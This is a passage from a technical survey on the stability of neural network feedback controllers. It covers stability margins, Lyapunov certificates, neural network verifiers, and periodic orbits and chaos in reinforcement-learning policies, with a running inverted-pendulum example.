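An accurate network may be unstable even without delay. In *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021) trained networks to copy the optimal control of an unstable, simplified model of fluid flow with 64 state variables and two controls. They trained ten networks of each type on each of five training set sizes, from 8 to 128 trajectories. They ran every network from the same 100 starting states at the edge of the training region and counted a network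 as a failure if any run did not settle.

Standard networks stabilised the flow only if they were very accurate, and some very accurate ones still failed. The paper calls the share of failures among networks with good test accuracy "surprisingly large". One network followed the optimal trajectory closely for about 15 time units before the state diverged.

A tiny error in the policy's torque can make the pendulum unstable. Adding 0.01·sin(1000θ) changes the torque by at most 0.01 newton-metres, which would hardly affect a test of accuracy. But at θ = 0 the added term raises the gradient by 10, which changes the angle gain from −15 to −5. Counteracting gravity requires a gain of magnitude at least 9.8, so the upright position is now unstable.

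The damage is small in this case. The rod moves away from upright until it leans about 0.002 radians, where the added torque has faded enough for it to come to rest. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues prove more generally that if the largest error anywhere in a region is small enough, trajectories that start near the target end up within a distance of it proportional to that error. The threshold depends on how strongly the optimal loop corrects deviations and how strongly the action affects the plant. However, a test set gives the largest error only at the sampled states, and in 64 dimensions the samples can easily miss the state with the worst error.

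To address this, the team added the network to an LQR controller, so that the network only has to learn the nonlinear corrections. In each of two versions of this design, all 50 networks stabilised every run, including networks with poor accuracy. An older version failed in 2 of 50 cases. Near the target, the network's slope can shift the gain slightly away from the LQR value, but the LQR's stability margins are usually wide enough to tolerate the difference.

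A follow-up, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (2022), removed even that shift. One of its designs adds the correction

[N(x) − N(x_f)]·(x − x_f)

to the LQR action, where x_f is the target and the network N outputs a matrix. At the target both factors are zero, so the correction and its slope vanish there. The gain then equals the LQR gain however badly the training went, which makes the loop locally stable by construction. On the same flow problem, these networks were about as accurate as standard ones and stabilised all 100 runs every time, whereas only the most accurate standard networks did. The proof covers only small deviations, so the evidence for larger ones is those 100 runs.

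A controller can also meet a safety limit and still be unstable. Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, studied a small power grid in which wind turbines feed in extra power when demand suddenly rises. The controller must keep the grid's frequency from dipping below a limit. They first fitted a linear feedback rule to the actions of an optimal controller. In simulation, this rule kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip, so a test of that dip alone would have passed it. The frequency then began to swing more and more widely.

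They refitted the rule, this time requiring its gains to be optimal for some quadratic cost, as an LQR's are. The new rule also met the limit, and the frequency settled. Neither rule was a neural network. Because a linear rule could not copy the optimal actions for disturbances of different sizes, the team also trained a network, with a stability condition from the start. In detailed simulations, the network kept the frequency from falling below about 59.5 hertz, the limit, after disturbances that would otherwise have taken it down to 59.35.

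### Training with a required margin

The stability condition that Kamal and colleagues use in training applies to the modelled grid. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, also require a stability margin. They use the *disk margin*, which allows gain and phase to change at the same time. A small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise a loop even when its separate gain and phase margins are both large. A change in gain can also reduce the phase margin, and vice versa. For example, if the pendulum's b falls to 0.8, which is well within its gain margin, its phase margin shrinks from about 9 degrees to 6.

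Their program alternates between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to improve the network's reward. The second tries to prove that the loop still has the required margin and, if the proof fails, replaces the network with a nearby one for which it succeeds. The experiment required a phase margin of at least 20 degrees and a gain margin of at least 3 decibels, which means the loop must stay stable when its gain is multiplied by any factor between about 0.7 and 1.4. The pendulum policy would meet the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

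The task was to steady a flexible rod on a cart in simulation, with a maximum reward of 4,000. Two kinds of network without a guaranteed stability margin reached about 3,000. The network with a margin guaranteed by proof reached about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same guarantee reached about 1,500. Requiring the guarantee therefore reduced the networks' reward by about a quarter. The comparison covers only rewards, so it does not show that the unrestricted networks were fragile.

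The proof also used a simpler model than the training did, one in which the rod is rigid. The guarantee therefore extends to the flexible rod only if the effect of the bending stays within the margin. Engineers use margins because they seldom have an exact model, and US aviation rules state requirements for flight controllers in terms of margins.

### A pendulum in the laboratory

Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, used hardware to test the effect of model error. They trained two policies with the same small network design to balance a pendulum on a motorised cart. One learned on a detailed model of their laboratory equipment, and the other on a simplified linear model that leaves out friction and some of the rotational energy. In simulation, both policies balanced the pendulum. The policy trained on the simplified model also balanced it in the detailed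 model, although the cart strayed slightly beyond its limit of 0.2 metres.

They then ran each policy five times on the real equipment. The policy from the simplified model failed in three of its runs, although nobody disturbed the pendulum in any of the five. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one failed run, and the cart ran off the track in the other two, after about 4 seconds and almost 30 seconds. In the remaining two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy from the detailed model kept the pendulum balanced, even when the experimenters' taps moved it by up to about 14 degrees.

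Xu and Tran looked for the cause by calculating how strongly each of twelve physical parameters affects the simulated motion. Friction on the cart, which the simplified model omits, ranked fifth for the policy that failed on the hardware and ninth for the one that worked. A motor constant ranked second for the failed policy and fifth for the other. On the detailed model, the failed policy balanced the pendulum from 20 per cent of about 81,000 sampled starting states, and the working policy did so from 57 per cent.

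The paper names the missing friction as a likely main cause, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy that failed on the hardware had balanced the detailed model in simulation, and that model includes the friction. The real friction may differ from the estimate, as Xu and Tran suggest. Delay and sensor noise are other possible causes, which the paper mentions as general hazards but leaves out of the parameter ranking. Calculating the delay margins of both policies and measuring the delay of the equipment would show whether delay alone could explain the failures.

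## Lyapunov certificates and the region of attraction

Stability margins concern small deviations. To find out how large a push a loop can recover from, an engineer needs its *region of attraction*, the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target. Xu and Tran estimated this region by running simulations from about 81,000 starting states. Sampling leaves the states between these points unchecked, and a machine with many state variables has too many states to sample densely. A *Lyapunov function* can show that the loop returns to its target from every state in a region, without simulating each one.

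### A function that can only fall

A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number, much as a ball rolling in a bowl has an energy that friction steadily reduces. If x* is the target, f the plant's equations and π the policy, V must meet three conditions in a region around x*:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V′(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 at every other state

The last line is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. It depends only on the direction of motion at each state, so checking it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

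The *level set* of V at c contains all states where V is at most c. Suppose this set is bounded and lies inside the region where the conditions hold. A trajectory that starts in the set can't leave, because V would have to rise above c. V therefore keeps falling along the trajectory except at the target, so the whole level set belongs to the region of attraction.

### A quadratic certificate for the pendulum

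With the policy u = −(15θ + ω), the pendulum near upright obeys θ'' = −5.2θ − ω. The obvious candidate is its energy, 5.2θ² + ω², which changes at the rate −2ω². That rate is zero whenever the rod is momentarily at rest, so the third condition fails. A mixed term repairs it. Try

V = p·θ² + θω + ω².

Its rate of change is

V′ = −5.2θ² + (2p − 11.4)·θω − ω²,

and p = 5.7 removes the middle term. The result, V = 5.7θ² + θω + ω², is positive everywhere except at upright, since it equals (ω + θ/2)² + 5.45θ².

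A linear loop has a quadratic Lyapunov function exactly when its eigenvalues all have negative real parts, so V has so far given no information about stability beyond what the eigenvalues give. V becomes useful when the motor's torque is limited. If the limit is 2 newton-metres, the calculation holds only where |15θ + ω| ≤ 2. The largest value of |15θ + ω| on the level set V = c is √(39.6·c), so the motor stays within its limit if c is at most 0.101.

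That level set is an ellipse that includes states where the rod is at rest up to 0.133 radians from upright, and states where it is upright and moving at up to 0.32 radians per second. The rod returns to upright from any state in the ellipse, and never leans more than 0.14 radians on the way. The proof still holds with sin θ back in place of θ, because the two differ by only about 0.3 per cent at the edge of the ellipse.

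### States from which no controller can recover

The motor's limit also makes some states hopeless under any policy. Combine angle and velocity into one number,

z = θ + ω/√9.8.

Since θ'' = 9.8θ + u, this number changes at the rate

z′ = √9.8·z + u/√9.8.

The strongest possible push against a positive z is u = −2. If z is greater than 2/9.8, or about 0.204, then z′ is positive even with that push, so z keeps growing and the rod falls. The same holds in the other direction, so recovery requires

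|θ + ω/√9.8| < 0.204.

A rod at rest at θ = 0.25 has z = 0.25 and is lost, meaning that the motor can't catch it before it falls, even if it could swing the rod up again afterwards. The motor can catch a rod at the same angle if the rod is moving back towards upright at more than about 0.14 radians per second.

This argument reverses the usual Lyapunov argument, because it proves failure by showing that z grows. It also shows how conservative the ellipse is. When released from rest, this policy recovers from any lean below 0.204 radians, but the certificate covers leans only up to 0.133 radians, where the motor reaches its limit and the input gradient drops to zero.

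The hopeless states also show why the proof needs a level set rather than just any region where V falls. In the box |θ| ≤ 0.1, |ω| ≤ 0.4, the torque never exceeds 1.9 newton-metres, so V falls at every state except the target. But the corner θ = 0.1, ω = 0.4 is a hopeless state, with z = 0.228. A rod that starts there leaves the box at once, while V is still falling, and never returns.

### Replacing each activation with bounds

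A neural policy has no formula as short as 15θ + ω, but all its nonlinearity comes from many copies of one simple function. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, build a proof on this fact. Take a tanh unit with input v and output w. Its graph lies between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β if

(w − α·v)·(β·v − w) ≥ 0.

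For tanh, the slopes 0 and 1 are valid bounds for every input, but they are too loose for a pendulum. They also hold for a network whose units all output zero, and the rod falls under such a network, so no proof based on these bounds can succeed. Tighter bounds hold over a limited range. For inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower slope can be as high as tanh(0.1)/0.1, or about 0.997.

For a plant that is linear apart from bounded terms of this kind, the method has four steps:

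1. Choose limits for the inputs to the first layer's units, and calculate the limits that follow for every later layer.
2. Find slopes α_i and β_i for each unit within its limits.
3. Search for a matrix P and weights λ_i ≥ 0 such that V = xᵀPx satisfies the inequality below for every state x and all values of the w_i.
4. Require the ellipse V ≤ 1 to lie where the limits from step 1 hold.

The inequality is

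V(next state) − V(x) + Σ_i λ_i·(w_i − α_i·v_i)·(β_i·v_i − w_i) ≤ −ε·|x|²,

with a small positive ε. In the actual network, every term of the sum is zero or positive, so V has to fall. *Semidefinite programming*, a standard form of optimization over matrices, carries out the search and favours large ellipses. The limits in step 1 involve a compromise. Narrow limits give accurate slopes but confine the ellipse, while wide ones leave room for a larger ellipse but loosen the slopes.

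Yin and colleagues applied the method to a pendulum policy they had trained with policy gradients, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. The network had two layers of 32 tanh units. The pendulum was a 0.15-kilogram weight on a half-metre rod, with friction and a motor limit of 0.7 newton-metres. They bounded sin θ and the motor's limit in the same way as the activations, for lean angles θ up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees). This gave an ellipse of starting states from which the rod provably returns to upright.

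The motor in this example can lift the rod from rest at every lean the proof considers, since gravity exerts a torque of about 0.49 newton-metres at 0.73 radians. In the running example, the motor can do this only up to about 0.2 radians.

### Learning a candidate and checking it

Regions of attraction are seldom ellipses. A neural network can represent a Lyapunov function whose level sets have more complicated shapes, and it can be trained by penalising every sampled state where a Lyapunov condition fails. The trained network is only a candidate Lyapunov function until the conditions are also checked at the states that were not sampled.

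Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN, a program that proves inequalities about neural networks. The program works on boxes, where each state variable has a lower and an upper limit, while the proof needs a level set. They therefore write the conditions as a choice. Let g(x) be the state one time step after x, B the box, ρ the height of the level set and κ a small positive number. Every x in B must satisfy one of the following:

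- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the level set and does not matter
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), and g(x) lies in B

If this holds throughout B, a trajectory that starts inside the level set stays in the box, and V shrinks by at least the fraction κ at every step. Very close to the target, V and its change are both almost zero, so rounding errors can hide their signs. For continuous-time systems, the usual solution is to leave a tiny level set around the target out of this check and prove that every trajectory enters it and stays there.

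To check such a condition, the program treats the policy, the plant and V as one long calculation, F(x), that must come out positive. It replaces each nonlinear step with a straight line below it and another above it. A ReLU unit whose input can be anywhere from −1 to 3, for example, outputs at most 0.75·(input + 1). The program then works backwards from the output to the state and arrives at a linear lower bound,

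F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

A linear function on a box has its lowest value at a corner, so that value is easy to find. If it is positive, the condition holds at every state in the box. This backward pass takes about as long as computing a saliency map's gradients, but its result is valid for the whole box.

When the bound is too loose to decide, the program cuts the box in two and tries again on each half. This procedure, called *branch-and-bound*, works because straight lines fit a curve better over a shorter range, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

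The pendulum gives a small example. Let the rod be at rest, leaning between 0.05 and 0.15 radians, and ask whether the policy's clipped torque is always stronger than gravity:

F(θ) = min(15θ, 2) − 9.8θ > 0.

The crudest method bounds the two terms separately. The torque is at least 0.75 and gravity is at most 1.47, so F is at least −0.72, which doesn't establish whether F is positive. Splitting the range at 0.1 shows that F is positive in the upper half, where the torque is at least 1.5 and so exceeds gravity. Splitting the lower half at 0.075 shows that F is positive there too. Bounding the torque with a straight line works better because it accounts for both terms depending on the same θ. Over the original range, the torque is at least 0.125 + 12.5θ, so F is at least 0.125 + 2.7θ, which is positive throughout the range without any splitting.

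### Proved, refuted or undecided

α,β-CROWN starts by looking for a state that violates the condition, using gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries one round of bounds and then branch-and-bound, continuing the search for violations in the smaller pieces. A run can end in three ways:

- *Proved*: the bounds establish the condition on every piece of the box.
- *Refuted*: the program has found a state that violates the condition.
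- *Undecided*: time runs out before either happens.

In the torque example, the range from 0.05 to 0.15 gives a proof. Extending it to 0.25 gives a refutation, because F(0.25) = −0.45. If the crude method had to stop before making any cuts, it would leave the original question undecided, even though the answer is yes.

*Counterexample-guided synthesis* uses refutations for training. A program adds the violating states to the training data, trains the candidate again and repeats the check until no violations remain. Li and colleagues point out that this often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. *Certified training* instead uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The program divides the box into pieces, penalises each piece whose lower bound is negative, and splits the pieces where training fails to raise the bound. For a simulated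 quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model that the program could verify five times faster than one trained with counterexamples.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

If V is a ReLU network, it is piecewise linear, like the ReLU policies that Cohan and colleagues studied. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to make the check exact. Its program starts in one linear region of V and crosses boundaries one by one until it has listed every region in the box.

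V is linear within each region, so its lowest value there occurs at a corner, and checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The gradient of V is also constant there, so the program only has to bound the motion of the plant and its policy, whereas a method that treats the whole box at once also has to bound V's nonlinearity. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

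They ran the check inside a counterexample loop, with the policies already trained and fixed. The table lists some of the systems for which the loop found a Lyapunov function and proved it valid.

| System | State variables | Neural policy | Units in V | Regions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 8, 8 | 37 | 11 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | 14, 14, 14 | 3,010 | 53 min |
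| Lorenz equations | 3 | none | 24, 24 | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | none | 8, 8, 8 | 107 | 77 s |

The ten-variable result comes from an epidemic model with no controller, which limits its relevance to robots. With a neural policy in the loop, a four-variable system took most of the one-hour limit. On the pendulum, a 2025 method that first estimates the region of attraction and then checks it with α,β-CROWN took almost ten minutes in total. On the arm, the same method produced a vanishingly small region in two runs and no certificate in the others. The comparison is uneven, since the methods used different networks and certified different regions.

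Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified. For the arm, this box allows each joint angle and velocity to deviate from the target by up to π/8, or 0.39. But the conditions alone guarantee less, as the corner of the pendulum's box showed. They guarantee that the arm returns to the target from any level set that fits inside the box, and from the rest of the box only if trajectories cannot leave it. The paper gives no volume for those level sets, so its results do not show how large a push the arm could recover from.

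### The Lyapunov benchmark of the 2026 competition

Verification programs compete every year on a common set of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 programs. Programs received 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, received none for an undecided problem, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished close behind. Most of the problems concern images and other uses of networks that don't involve control.

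The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the Lyapunov stability of a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Each of its 80 problems is to verify the stability conditions on a random ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, and the time limit averages less than half a minute. A single proof therefore covers only one ring, not the whole region of attraction. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had used certified training to train the policy and V jointly.

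Another benchmark, cersyve, has 12 problems about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Such a certificate shows that the state stays within given limits, but the state need not settle at a target. The three best programs proved six of the problems and refuted the other six. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that never splits the box, also found six counterexamples but could not decide the six problems that the best programs proved. An undecided result therefore often reflects the program more than the policy.

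Proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. In the main track, the organisers recorded one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall. They hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that others can check.

### Why a missing certificate does not predict failure

If a check refutes a candidate V, the loop may still be stable, because another V might work. Suppose the pendulum's weight increases from 1 to 1.25 kilograms. The loop is still stable because this change is within its gain margin, but V = 5.7θ² + θω + ω² now rises at some states, such as θ = 0.02 with ω = 0.1. A verifier would correctly report that state as a counterexample, but the rod would still return to upright if released there.

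Yarbrough and colleagues saw the same thing during training on the robot arm. An early candidate for V violated the conditions in 545 regions, and a later candidate violated them in only one. Since the policy stayed the same and the loop eventually found a V that passed, the 545 violations reflected how badly the early V was trained.

The chosen family of functions may also contain no suitable V. *Hyperlyve* uses a known example with two state variables:

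x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁·x₂, x₂′ = −x₂.

Every trajectory of this system goes to zero, yet mathematicians have proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane. In about eight seconds, Yarbrough and colleagues' program found a ReLU function that is a Lyapunov function on a box extending 10 units in each direction.

Finally, the check may take too long. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave a valid Lyapunov function for the robot arm to α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, neither had produced a result after an hour, while *Hyperlyve* proved it valid in 143 seconds.

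An engineer needs different evidence to predict failure. For one starting state, a simulated trajectory that ends in a fall is enough. An argument like the one about z can cover a whole region of starting states, and it applies to every policy that uses the same motor.

### The plant behind the proof

A certificate is a theorem about a particular set of equations. The pendulum's ellipse holds for a one-kilogram weight and a motor that responds without delay. With a weight of 1.67 kilograms, V rises from every state in which the rod is at rest and leaning, and the rod falls. A delay of more than about 66 milliseconds also makes the loop unstable. In both cases the original proof is still correct, but its equations no longer describe the machine.

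LSNC-ReLU replaces the quadcopter's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof therefore applies only to that network. Extending it to the equations themselves would require bounding the difference between the two.

Engineers can include some of this uncertainty in the proof. The same V works for every pendulum weight between about 0.82 and 1.12 kilograms, so the ellipse is safe across that range. Yin and colleagues extend their method to plants with bounded unmodelled behaviour, including time delays, and look for a single V that works for all such plants. Li and colleagues treat a disturbance, such as wind, as an extra bounded input, and prove that the state stays in the level set for every disturbance within those bounds. Both approaches cover only the uncertainty that the engineer includes, and allowing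 for more uncertainty usually shrinks the certified region or eliminates it.

### Policies trained to be certified

The policies in these successes were trained differently from typical deep reinforcement learning policies. The LSNC-ReLU policy was trained together with its Lyapunov function, under a penalty from a verifier. The robot arm's policy was trained together with a proof of convergence. An ordinary policy is trained only to increase its return, and that objective does not favour functions that a verifier can bound tightly.

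Yin and colleagues' pendulum policy is the closest to an ordinary policy, but it has only two state variables, while Yu and colleagues' walking policy receives 64 inputs. For a policy of that size, current verifiers will most likely return "undecided", whether or not the robot is stable. Certificates are therefore more useful to an engineer who can choose how to train the policy than to one who has to assess a finished network.

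Even for the small pendulum policy, Yin and colleagues had to fix all the network's biases at zero during training so that it would output exactly zero torque at upright. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. If the policy in the worked pendulum example had a constant error of 0.1 newton-metres, the rod would settle 0.019 radians from upright. A Lyapunov function centred on upright would then not meet the Lyapunov conditions, even though the rod would stay up.

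## Oscillation and chaos in policies with high returns

A policy can keep a machine upright and earn a high average return while the machine sways, spins or wanders forever without settling. A Lyapunov certificate rules out such motion within its region, because the Lyapunov function V cannot keep decreasing along a motion that returns to its starting point. Most trained policies have no certificate, so researchers look for these motions directly.

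### A sway that costs almost nothing

A *periodic orbit* is a motion that repeats for ever without settling at the target. Suppose that further training changes the pendulum policy to

u = −15θ + (1 − 400θ²)·ω.

Within 0.05 radians of upright, the velocity term now pushes in the direction of motion, so small swings grow. Further out, it pushes against the motion, so large swings shrink. The rod ends up swaying about 0.1 radians (6 degrees) to each side, roughly every 2.8 seconds.

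Under the reward formula of the Farama Foundation's pendulum task, this sway lowers the reward by less than 0.01 per step, or about 1.7 over a 200-step episode. That loss would go unnoticed, because good policies average about −150 on the task and their returns vary widely with the starting angle.

The gradient with respect to velocity is +1 when the rod is upright, so an engineer who knows that damping requires a negative sign could spot the problem there. At 0.1 radians, however, the gradient is −3, which looks like strong damping. The closed-loop eigenvalues for the upright position, +0.5 ± 2.2i, show that the rod cannot settle, but not how far it will sway.

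### The same controllers in a slightly different simulator

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such motions in controllers of different sizes. They used the pendulum task and a cart-pole task, in which a motorised cart has to swing a pole up and balance it. For each task they trained a deep network with TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. They then fitted a small network (10 hidden units for the pendulum, 25 for the cart-pole) and short algebraic formulas to the deep network's behaviour, and tuned the constants in the formulas to raise the return. They also tested a pendulum formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published:

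u = −7.08·sin θ − (13.39·sin θ + 3.12·ω)/cos θ + 0.27.

Between training and testing, they changed the *integrator*, the rule a simulator uses to advance the motion in short time steps. The explicit Euler rule updates the angle with the old velocity, while the semi-implicit rule updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the angle. Both approach the true motion as the steps get shorter. The pendulum's training simulator uses the semi-implicit rule with steps of 0.05 seconds, and the cart-pole's uses the explicit rule with steps of 0.01 seconds. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes.

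| Controller | Pendulum, training integrator | Pendulum, other integrator | Cart-pole, training integrator | Cart-pole, other integrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | not tested | not tested |
| Fitted formula | −165 | −659 | 334 | 220 |
| Small network | −157 | −304 | 333 | 273 |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | 383 | 381 |

In the training simulator, the published formula performed as well as the deep network on the pendulum. With the other integrator, the formula's losses more than quadrupled, while the deep network's return hardly changed.

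To find the cause, Cyranka and colleagues used an evolutionary search. It simulates episodes from random starting states, draws new starting states near those that collected the largest penalties, and repeats. In pendulum episodes of 1,000 steps with the changed integrator, the worst return it found was −5,391 for the published formula, −747 for the small network and −401 for the deep one.

Some bad trajectories are not practical hazards. One fitted formula's worst return in the training simulator was −9,869.6, or −π² per step, which is the reward for hanging motionless. The formula gives zero torque in exactly that position but amplifies the slightest swing, so a real pendulum would not stay there.

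### Proving that a motion repeats for ever

A simulation that seems to repeat might still be drifting slowly, or rounding errors might be producing the repetition. Cyranka and colleagues therefore proved that the orbits exist. They put the m states of a suspected orbit in one list X and defined G(X) as the list of each state minus the state that the simulator computes from the previous one. For the first state, the previous one is the last state in X, and whole turns of the rod are ignored. X is an exact periodic orbit if G(X) = 0.

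The simulation supplies an approximate orbit X̄. Let DG be the matrix of derivatives of G, and A an approximate inverse of it. The program calculates three bounds:

- ‖A·G(X̄)‖ ≤ Y, the size of the remaining mismatch
- ‖I − A·DG(X̄)‖ ≤ Z₀, the error in the approximate inverse
- ‖A·(DG(X) − DG(X̄))‖ ≤ Z₂ for every X within a distance r of X̄, the amount by which the derivatives vary nearby

If Z₀ + Z₂ < 1 and Y/(1 − Z₀ − Z₂) ≤ r, there is exactly one true orbit within distance r. This is because the correction step X − A·G(X) then moves all nearby lists closer together, so repeating it leads to a single list that no longer changes.

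*Interval arithmetic* makes the bounds rigorous. The computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outwards after every operation. For example, multiplying a number between 1.9 and 2.1 by a number between 3 and 3.1 gives a result between 5.7 and 6.51. The intervals can become too wide to be useful over a long simulation, especially with a large network in the control loop. The orbit proof avoids most of this growth because it encloses all the states at once.

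For the published formula, the team proved that orbits exist with the explicit rule at steps of 0.05 seconds and with both rules at four step sizes from 0.01 to 0.001 seconds. In each orbit the rod keeps spinning and loses at least 0.198 in reward at every step. At the smallest step size, one turn takes 1.84 seconds under one rule and 1.87 under the other. This agreement suggests that the spinning comes from the pendulum's physics and that the training simulator was too coarse to show it. In that simulator, the rod settled upright in all 100 runs from different starting angles.

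The integrator is part of the plant, so the formula's relevance scores for a given observation are the same whether the rod settles or spins. The closed-loop eigenvalues at upright do not predict the spinning either. With steps of 0.05 seconds, their magnitudes are about 0.73 under the semi-implicit rule and 0.81 under the explicit one, so a nearly upright rod settles in both cases, and the spinning starts from states farther from upright.

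Cyranka and colleagues proved that another fitted formula, whose average return was −207, has periodic orbits in the training simulator itself, without changing the integrator.

They found no stable periodic orbit for the deep network on the pendulum, but proved that some exist for the deep network on the cart-pole, at step sizes within about 2 per cent of the nominal ones. They believe this is the first such proof for a deep network controller. In these orbits the pole rocks by 3 to 3.5 degrees about every 0.7 seconds, and the average reward is about 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. This motion would be acceptable if the written requirement set a limit of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), but not if it set a limit of 2 degrees.

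### Readable formulas and their failures

The formulas are the easiest controllers to read, and their average returns fell the most when the integrator changed. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that robustness grows with the number of parameters, but a handful of controllers on two tasks is weak evidence for such a general rule. The formulas and small networks were also copies of a deep network, so their weakness may come from the copying rather than their size.

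The worst cases on the cart-pole do not follow the same order. In 2,000-step episodes with the semi-implicit rule, the largest penalty the search found was about 41,000 for the fitted formula and 2.7 million for the small network. The deep network did well in that test, but its worst penalty was about 396,000 when the step size was halved. Simple feedback can also work on hardware, as the linear policies of Xie and colleagues did.

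The formula's readability would have helped predict one failure. On some cart-pole trajectories, the fitted formula kept the pole almost upright while the cart ran off the track at increasing speed. The formula contains the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not the cart's position or velocity. Any relevance score for those two missing inputs would therefore be zero at every time step. An engineer who knew that the cart had to stay on its track could have predicted from these zeros that the formula would not bring it back.

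### How fast trajectories separate

A motion can also go on for ever without repeating. The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how quickly two nearly identical trajectories separate. If δ₀ is their tiny initial distance and δ_t their distance after time t, then

λ = (1/t)·ln(δ_t/δ₀),

in the limit of a very small δ₀ and a very long t. A system has one exponent for each state variable, and the largest eventually dominates. If it is negative, nearby trajectories converge. If it is positive, they separate exponentially. *Chaos* is the case where they separate but remain within a bounded region.

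For a trajectory that settles at an equilibrium, the largest Lyapunov exponent is the largest real part of the closed-loop eigenvalues, which is −0.5 per second for the original pendulum policy. For the swaying rod it is zero, because a second rod slightly ahead in the same sway stays ahead by the same amount of time. Lyapunov exponents therefore do not detect every bad motion, because a rod that spins forever on a stable orbit is not chaotic.

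Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the Lyapunov exponents of trained policies. Their program makes one copy of the state for each dimension of the state space, shifts it by 10⁻⁴ in that dimension, and runs all the copies alongside the original for 1,000 steps. Every 10 steps, it records how much each deviation has grown and resets them all to their original size. It also makes them perpendicular again, because otherwise they would soon all point in the direction of fastest growth. The average logarithm of the growth gives the exponents. Young and Pugeault repeated this from 20 starting states.

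Policies were trained with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, three times each. The table shows the sign of the largest Lyapunov exponent.

| Task | SAC and TD3 | Dreamer V3 | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point to a target | negative | positive | 0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | negative | positive | 0 |
| Swinging the pole up first | negative | positive | 0 |
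| Two-legged walker: standing, walking, running | positive | positive | 0 |
| Running "cheetah" | positive | positive | 0 |

Wherever the largest Lyapunov exponent was positive, the sum of all the exponents was negative, and this combination indicates chaos. The largest exponent is zero when the motors do nothing, so the policies must be causing the chaos. However, an exponent of zero does not mean the walker is safe, because it collapses when its motors do nothing.

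For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, the exponent was 0.16 per step. At that rate, a deviation doubles about every four steps and grows from 10⁻⁴ to 1 in fewer than 60 steps. In a run with SAC, Young and Pugeault turned the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees at the start. The motion was visibly different after about 50 steps, and the total reward also changed significantly.

A relevance score could not have predicted that the two runs would separate. Before they do, their observations are almost identical, so their torques and relevance scores are too. The gap between the runs grows because many small effects of the policy and the plant multiply over successive steps, and a score at one step covers only the policy's contribution to that step.

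### Chaos without danger, and danger without chaos

Young and Pugeault argue that chaos makes safe behaviour impossible to guarantee, because no sensor measures the state exactly. Their argument holds for predicting the exact trajectory, but safety usually requires only that the trajectory stays out of a forbidden set of states. For example, two walkers can be at different points in their stride without either falling.

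They also calculated an exponent for the reward alone, which shows whether nearby starting states lead to similar rewards. On the three simpler tasks with Dreamer V3, the states diverged but the rewards converged. The trajectories kept circling in a region where the reward was high. For the walker and the cheetah, the reward's exponent was also positive, so the rewards diverged as well. On the walking task, the policy did well on average, but some small perturbations led to much lower returns than others. Testing such a policy from a few starting states therefore reveals little about its worst case.

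To reduce the chaos, the team changed the training of Dreamer V3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside that model. They added a *regularizer* that penalises the policy when three predicted futures from the same state differ. The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks but became negative only on the point-moving task. On the walking task it fell from 0.161 to 0.141, and the return hardly changed. On the seventh task, cart-pole swing-up, it rose from 0.015 to 0.024.

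They then added noise to the observations. The regularizer raised the noisy returns on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two. The four included the cart-pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen, but not standing, where it had fallen the most, from 0.169 to 0.065. So the exponent did not reliably predict how well a policy would cope with noise.

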